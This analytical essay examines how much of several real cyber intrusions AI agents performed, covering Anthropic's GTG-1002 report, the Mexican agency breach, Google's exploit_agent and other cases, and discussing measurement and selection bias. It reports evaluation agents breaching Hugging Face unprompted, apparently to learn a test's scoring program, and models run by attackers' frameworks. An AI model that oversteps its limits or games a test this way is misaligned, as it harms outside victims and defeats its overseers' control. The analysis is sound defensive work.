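Security researchers criticized the report within days, mostly because it contained little technical evidence. Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise, such as addresses and file fingerprints, so that others can find the same intruder in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained on LinkedIn that Anthropic had published none and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a specialist who goes by djnn adds that outsiders could verify very little of it. Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators privately to companies and laboratories it has agreements with.

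Private sharing helps those partners but doesn't let anyone else check the account. A full list of indicators would mainly prove that the attacks took place, without showing who made the decisions. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, raised questions more relevant to how much the AI did on its own. She wrote that outsiders didn't know how often people had to intervene, where the model hallucinated, how reliable its results were, or which tasks it sped up compared with ordinary tools. To answer her, Anthropic would have had to publish counts and examples from the logs, which it could have done without naming a victim.

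Others would find it difficult to supply this evidence. The Stack contrasts the report with one from the security firm Volexity, which in October 2025 described a different group, believed to be linked to China. Volexity's report, unlike Anthropic's, included technical indicators. Volexity saw the attacks from the outside, and concluded from the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions that it was using language models. Such evidence can suggest that an intruder used AI, but it can't yield a percentage. Anthropic had the logs needed to calculate one, and Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* points out that the company could discover the campaign only because the group used a proprietary model.

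Other critics distrust Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-source models out of existence. Security researcher Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Anthropic does have something to gain, since the report recommends AI for defence and mentions that the company's investigators relied on Claude. The Stack also reports that Anthropic's head of security claimed in 2024 that one of its models could find complex vulnerabilities, then backed away from the claim after a researcher showed that the model had apparently invented the flaw and the fix.

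These are good reasons to want independent evidence, but they don't show that the figure is wrong. Some of what Anthropic disclosed was embarrassing to the company, since its product had helped spies break into major organisations and had misled them about the results. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was releasing open models. The vagueness of "tactical work" is a more concrete problem than anyone's motives, because readers can examine the term without guessing at intentions.

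A third group of objections concerns the tools. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that penetration testers have used for years, and Beaumont noted that defenders already have ways to detect such techniques. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise thought the campaign sped things up for a tiny fraction of attackers without changing the threat much. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 per cent figure. She regarded the operation as a hybrid of human direction and AI execution, and thought existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar gains.

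Uren replies that the novelty was the framework. He thinks the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a normal operation, and that a research project would naturally use common tools. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, similarly told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that he was worried by how far the AI coordinated them.

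I think both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. The common tools matter most to a defender who wants to recognise the attack. Somebody who wants to know whether the AI or ordinary automation did the work would need to run the framework against test networks with a fixed script in place of Claude. PentestEval made a similar comparison between an ordinary scanner and a GPT-4o pipeline, but nobody seems to have published one for GTG-1002's framework.

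The small number of successes has been raised as an objection, but it is not evidence of low autonomy, since an agent can fail without human help. If "a handful" means five, the group succeeded at about one target in six. That rate is hard to judge because nobody knows how often the same group succeeds by hand, and Anthropic may have stopped some intrusions before they could succeed.

But the failures could have inflated the autonomy share, because people intervened mostly in the later phases, which the group did not reach at most targets. In a hypothetical campaign, the AI works for three hours and a person for five minutes in each of 25 failed attempts, and the AI works for ten hours and people for four in each of five successful ones. The AI's share of the hours is then 85 per cent overall, but 97 per cent in the failures and 71 per cent in the successes. A separate figure for the successful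 intrusions would be more informative, but Anthropic did not publish one.

Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the model could have performed so well. He asked why it would do what attackers wanted 90 per cent of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. Part of the answer is that GTG-1002 had put a lot of work into its framework, and that Claude did give the attackers nonsense too. Later tests have also made the claim more believable. In 2026, agents finished AISI's 32-step network attack without help, and RAND's researchers solved their trial's challenges with almost no intervention. But those agents used newer models. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about five months after Anthropic detected the campaign, never finished AISI's attack. The model used in September 2025 would probably have needed weak networks or help from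 people, and GTG-1002 may have had both.

A Chinese state group using an American company's model was likely to be noticed. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected such a group to build its own system in secret, and suggested that it wanted the publicity. If she is right, or if Uren is right that the campaign was an experiment, the operators may have kept their own involvement low on purpose. The 80 to 90 per cent figure would then show how much of an intrusion a well-funded group could automate in 2025, and would be a poor estimate of how much ordinary intruders automated.

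That distinction has probably become less important since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that this way of working has spread to every class of intruder the company investigated, and that people still set the targets and review what the AI extracts.

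## Other real intrusions with a reported human and AI share

Anthropic could estimate the AI's share of GTG-1002's campaign because it had the intruders' exchanges with Claude. In other cases, investigators worked from files on attackers' servers, a developer's logs of its own agents or the records of banned accounts. Some counted commands and others phases, agents or techniques, so their figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's or with each other.

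On 27 August 2025, Anthropic published a threat report on the earliest of these cases, in which an extortionist used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations. Claude helped break in, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand. Nobody measured the AI's share of the work. When Anthropic announced the espionage campaign that November, it wrote that, by contrast, people had still been in the loop in the earlier case, directing the operations. That description would fit whether the AI did 30 per cent of the work or 80 per cent. It also leaves out the AI's part in decisions such as the size of a ransom, which one might expect a criminal to make himself.

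### Prompts and commands in the Mexican breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an intruder broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took tax, vehicle and civil records. The Israeli company Gambit Security investigated the case. It published a first account on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*.

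The intruder used Claude Code to work inside the networks and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, then gave Claude new tasks based on that analysis. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point's research arm, reports that investigators recovered 1,088 of the intruder's prompts and 5,317 commands carried out by the AI, over 34 sessions, from the intruder's servers. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* reports that AI-assisted workflows generated about 75 per cent of the remote command activity.

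If the 5,317 commands are that 75 per cent, the total was about 7,100, and the attacker issued about 1,770 by hand. Prompts are also human actions, and counting them lowers the AI's share to 65 per cent (5,317 of about 8,200). Neither percentage measures labour, because a prompt can take anywhere from a few seconds to an hour.

In the Mexican operation, the attacker wrote about 120 prompts per agency, whereas Anthropic counted four to six critical decision points per campaign for GTG-1002. A prompt and a critical decision are different units, so these figures do not establish that the Mexican operation was more hands-on. Many of its 1,088 prompts may have been as trivial as "continue", and GTG-1002's operators may have typed many prompts that Anthropic did not consider critical. Each prompt in Mexico led to an average of about five commands, which is close to the number of actions a novice's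 instruction produced in Anthropic's study of programming sessions. However, an expert who wanted close control over a break-in might get the same ratio.

A count of prompts may also overstate how much the attacker decided. In Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, describes thousands of reports in which ChatGPT advised the operator which internal targets to attack next and which credentials to use. If a person passes such advice on to Claude, the prompt counts as human input even though ChatGPT largely made the decision. Check Point Research also mentions steps that Claude took without a prompt after gaining control of a server.

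Publications disagree on the number of attackers and victims. Check Point Research describes a single operator, and Live Science a small group. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, gives an earlier count of ten agencies and a financial institution. The number of attackers matters most, because three people each working full time for seven weeks would have supplied three times as much labour as one, even if the AI's share of commands were the same.

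The evidence is still better than for GTG-1002 in one respect because, according to Check Point Research, the Mexican case left a forensic record that outsiders could recover. Anthropic also investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which supports the description of what happened but not the 75 per cent figure.

Later descriptions made the operation sound more automatic. IT-Online, covering Check Point's annual report of July 2026, cites the 5,317 commands as an example of AI running attacks "with minimal human direction between steps". The attacker gave a new prompt about every fifth command, so "minimal" understates the human involvement. The annual report attributes the number to "industry reports", so it is not an independent count.

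### Attacks with no person between the steps

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of weaknesses "without a human in the loop for the first time". The evidence came from an unprotected server that held a system called exploit_agent. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the system connects several language models. It examines security updates to popular web applications, looks for the flaw that each update repairs, and writes and launches an attack on it.

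Google did not show that any of these attacks succeeded. The server held data stolen from victims, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that the data had been stolen using an exploit from this system. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the operator may have got in that way. A comment in a configuration file called the system a "pilot", which suggests that the operator was still trying it out.

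Launching an exploit automatically is a weak sign of success, since AI-written exploits often fail, as most did in PentestEval. Google's analysts saw the same problem outside the laboratory when hundreds of exploits that did not work appeared online after two flaws in the programming language PHP became public in October. Security researchers had to check each one.

The claim also covers only part of an intrusion. In the pump case, exploit_agent would have taken over initial access and perhaps some of the reconnaissance. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it, but it is unclear from the reporting whether an agent or a person ran them. People built the system, connected it to the models and probably chose the victims, since Google's data suggest an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

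Headlines overstated the finding. Google titled its short summary *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) and used the post to promote its security products, and the technology site TechRadar wrote of *the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. But Google expects sophisticated attacks of that kind only in the next three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

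In September 2026, the security firm GreyNoise described a campaign against PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. NDTV reports that the attacker used hundreds of AI agents to develop, test and launch the attacks. The campaign compromised at least 440 servers at 395 organisations, and the attacker obtained deeper system secrets from 147 victims. In contrast to the previous case, GreyNoise could show real damage but did not report how much of the work people did and how much AI did.

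The campaign's speed gives some indication of the agents' share of the work. The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in just under four hours. That period included the development work, in which the agents could have replaced skilled labour, but GreyNoise did not compare it with the time a person would need. The attacker also compromised at least 11 organisations within 26 seconds, too fast for anyone to approve each break-in. This is weaker evidence, because an ordinary script can launch a working attack against a list of addresses just as fast.

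Check Point Research describes another large operation, in which a program called Bissa Scanner checked millions of web addresses and made more than 900 confirmed break-ins. The operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the program, and AI also helped to pick out the most valuable victims. AI probably sent almost none of the commands to victims, but it may have saved the operator many hours, which would count towards its share if the measure were skilled work.

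### Forty-four agents and 19 organisations

TrendAI (2026), a security company, reported in July that an AI agent had run reconnaissance and lateral movement by itself inside a target network. In October, the company published three more cases it had reconstructed from attackers' servers. Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), a Japanese account of the investigation, describes an attacker who divided reconnaissance, finding and exploiting weaknesses, keeping access, stealing information and writing reports among 44 agents. Within a short period that month, the agents tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan.

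The attacker split the job into 44 parts, but that number does not measure autonomy, because one agent doing the same tasks in turn could have done as much of the work. The list of phases is more useful, but it describes what the system was built to do. TrendAI confirmed serious compromises at only some of the organisations and found no evidence of a successful break-in or theft at many others. Where the agents found no way in, they never reached the later phases.

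If, for example, the agents broke into four of the 19 organisations, they would have carried out all five phases after the choice of target at those four, but only reconnaissance, a failed attempt at entry and a report at the other 15. "Automated from reconnaissance to theft" would then be true of the system but of only about a fifth of its attacks. According to NDTV, every organisation got a report in the same format with its own log of evidence, so TrendAI may have had the material to publish results phase by phase. Counting human interventions would also require the operator's instructions to the agents.

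In the other two cases, people directed much more of the work. In one, a person used a language model to plan attacks and develop tools, and stole land records, commercial records, login details and email. In the other, an experienced attacker apparently used AI only to write scripts and tools, in at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. TrendAI inferred the use of AI from the style of the scripts and had no direct evidence of it. All three attackers worked in simplified Chinese, but TrendAI did not establish that they were connected.

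### The Hugging Face breach

People chose the target, or at least the kind of target, in nearly all these cases. The exception is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI found a week later that its agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. No person had directed them to attack Hugging Face.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The agents therefore chose the target and broke in without an operator, although people had written the test, started it and paid for the computing.

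The AI's share of the commands or decisions during the attack was presumably close to 100 per cent. The ratio of 700 to 1,200 would be a misleading substitute because it measures how many agents took part, not how much of the work AI did. If OpenAI had started only the 700 agents that took part, the ratio would have been 100 per cent, and the attack might have been the same.

The case is strong evidence that agents can choose a victim and enter a real company's systems without being told to. It is weaker evidence of what criminals can do, since few of them could run 1,200 agents on a leading developer's models. The agents also had no buyer to satisfy, whereas in the pump case somebody would still have to judge whether the stolen drawings were the ones the buyer ordered.

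### What the holders of 832 banned accounts asked for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers ordinary cases, which give a different picture from a few remarkable ones. It presents the full analysis of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking, matching each user's requests to Claude with techniques in MITRE's catalogue and producing 13,873 observations.

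The users relied on AI mostly for preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement at all. Lateral movement made up an even smaller share of the recorded activity, at 0.7 per cent of observations.

The 6.5 per cent is the share of the 832, 54 in all, known to have used AI for lateral movement. It doesn't measure how much of that movement AI carried out or how often it succeeded. Lateral movement is possible only after getting into a network, and some of the 832 probably never did. If only 108 got in, the 54 would be half of those who could have used AI for lateral movement. Others may have moved laterally by hand or with another company's model.

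The type of tool is also weak evidence of autonomy. Guru and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the users had misused Claude Code, which can run commands by itself, yet most requests concerned preparation. Users who had only the chat interface received similar risk scores to those who used the coding agent. An agent can write a piece of malware and stop there, so a person with access to one may still carry out the whole intrusion.

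The study also shows that the number of techniques an account uses is a poor guide to skill or risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 used 30, compared with a median of 16 for all accounts, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk used more than 30.

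Each technique counts once, whether Claude explained it in a chat or carried it out unattended against 30 organisations. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffolding linked the techniques together and let Claude decide what to do next. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for that kind of coordination. The count is also uncertain, since MITRE's entry on the campaign lists 26 techniques and Anthropic found 30.

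### The additive risk score

Anthropic gave every account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score adds up ratings of how threatening the user is, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. GTG-1002 scored 100.

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them should fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that an account still stands out when one is zero or unknown. Their example is a beginner who accidentally produces a dangerous program while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplication would give this person a score of zero because they had no malicious intent, even though the model helped a great deal.

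The invented accounts below show the effect. For simplicity, each part runs from 0 to 1 and has equal weight, though Anthropic's score may work differently.

| Invented account | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Score by adding | Score by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner who makes a dangerous program by accident | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 50 | 0 |
| Malware author with no known victim | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
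| Skilled criminal who needs little help | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 4.5 |
| State-backed spy who relies on AI throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the parts keeps the first two accounts visible to investigators, as intended. But it also gives three very different people the same score, even though the AI did most of the work for one of them and almost none for another. Anyone interested in the division of labour would need the middle part of the score separately.

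Guru and colleagues state that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure how much of an attack the AI carried out on its own. GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum, even though people approved the main steps, so a later group that needed no approvals could not score higher. A state-backed group that broke into government systems would also score highly on threat and impact even if it used AI sparingly, so GTG-1002's maximum score is poor evidence that the method detects autonomy.

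Some of the study's results may partly reflect how Anthropic built the score. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but the score gives more weight to hands-on techniques like this one. They checked for a similar problem with technical skill and found that removing it from the score barely changed the ranking. Removing the extra weight on hands-on techniques in the same way would show how much of the gap remains.

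Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in accounts at medium risk or above. If investigators learned to recognise intruders who worked inside networks, they would have found more of them in the second half of the year even if the true number had not changed.

### How selection distorts the cases

All the operations in Check Point Research's digest became known through attackers' mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defences. An attacker who secures his server and runs a model on his own computer would probably not appear in such a digest.

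This can make AI-run intrusions look more common than they are. Suppose attackers use AI in 100 intrusions, 20 run mostly by agents and 80 mostly by people. An AI company notices 30 per cent of the agent-run intrusions, because they send unusual numbers of requests, and 5 per cent of the human-run ones. It would know of six agent-run intrusions and four human-run ones, so 60 per cent of its known cases would be agent-run, compared with 20 per cent of all 100.

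The bias can also run the other way. Attackers who want to automate a whole intrusion have good reason to avoid a company that can ban them halfway through, and some use other people's accounts. Help Net Security reports that Google's incident responders dealt with several cases in 2026 in which intruders took over a victim's paid access to AI models. Requests made through a stolen account appear to come from the customer who pays for it. A company that sees few autonomous intrusions may therefore be seeing only those whose operators did not hide.

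Seeing only one side of an intrusion distorts the measured share within a case as well. It probably inflated the AI's share for GTG-1002, but it can also hide some of the AI's work. In the Mexico case, Anthropic's records alone would have shown Claude's commands but not GPT-4.1's analysis. Investigators who have the attacker's server can see both if he kept the logs there, but they can't see what he did on his own computer.

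Victims, by contrast, can record the commands that reach their machines but often can't tell whether a person or an AI chose them. Check Point Research thinks AI-run commands resemble skilled human activity closely enough to escape current behavioural controls, but Google's analysts find that today's attack frameworks leave recognisable traces because their makers favour speed over stealth. Both may be right about different tools, since a person directing Claude step by step wouldn't necessarily leave the traces that an automated framework does.

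Counts of attackers' equipment avoid some of these problems. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that investigators led by Japan's computer emergency centre found about 1,000 such servers between October and mid-November 2026. But the count does not show how much the operators did by hand, or how many organisations they attacked, since one server could have been used against hundreds or none.

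Most of the investigators also sell security products or AI models. Gambit had announced $61 million in funding the week before its first report on Mexico. Reporting a "first" gets a company more attention than reporting an intrusion in which AI wrote a few scripts, so unusual cases are probably overrepresented among those published. TrendAI is a useful exception because it published two human-led cases beside the one with 44 agents.

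The table sets these cases beside GTG-1002 and keeps the unit with each figure.

| Case | Unit | Reported share | Human role | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | "Tactical work" | 80 to 90% by AI | Chose targets, approved main steps | Anthropic, from its own logs |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | None | None | Directed the operations | Anthropic, in words only |
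| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | Remote commands | About 75% by AI | Wrote 1,088 prompts, did some work by hand | Gambit, from the attacker's servers |
| Bissa Scanner, 2025–26 | None | None | Ran the scanner, with AI help on code and choice of victims | Check Point Research |
| PaperCut servers, 2026 | Organisations compromised | None (at least 395 victims) | Not measured | GreyNoise |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Steps without a person | Finding and exploiting flaws; no proven success | Built the system, probably chose the victims | Google, from an exposed server |
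| 44 agents, 2026 | Phases the system could cover | Reconnaissance to report; serious compromise at only some of 19 or more targets | Set up the system; interventions not counted | TrendAI, from the attacker's server |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents taking part | About 700 of 1,200 | Set up the test, did not direct the attack | METR |
| 832 banned accounts, 2025–26 | Accounts using AI for a technique | 67.3% for malware, 6.5% for lateral movement | Not measured | Anthropic, from accounts it caught |
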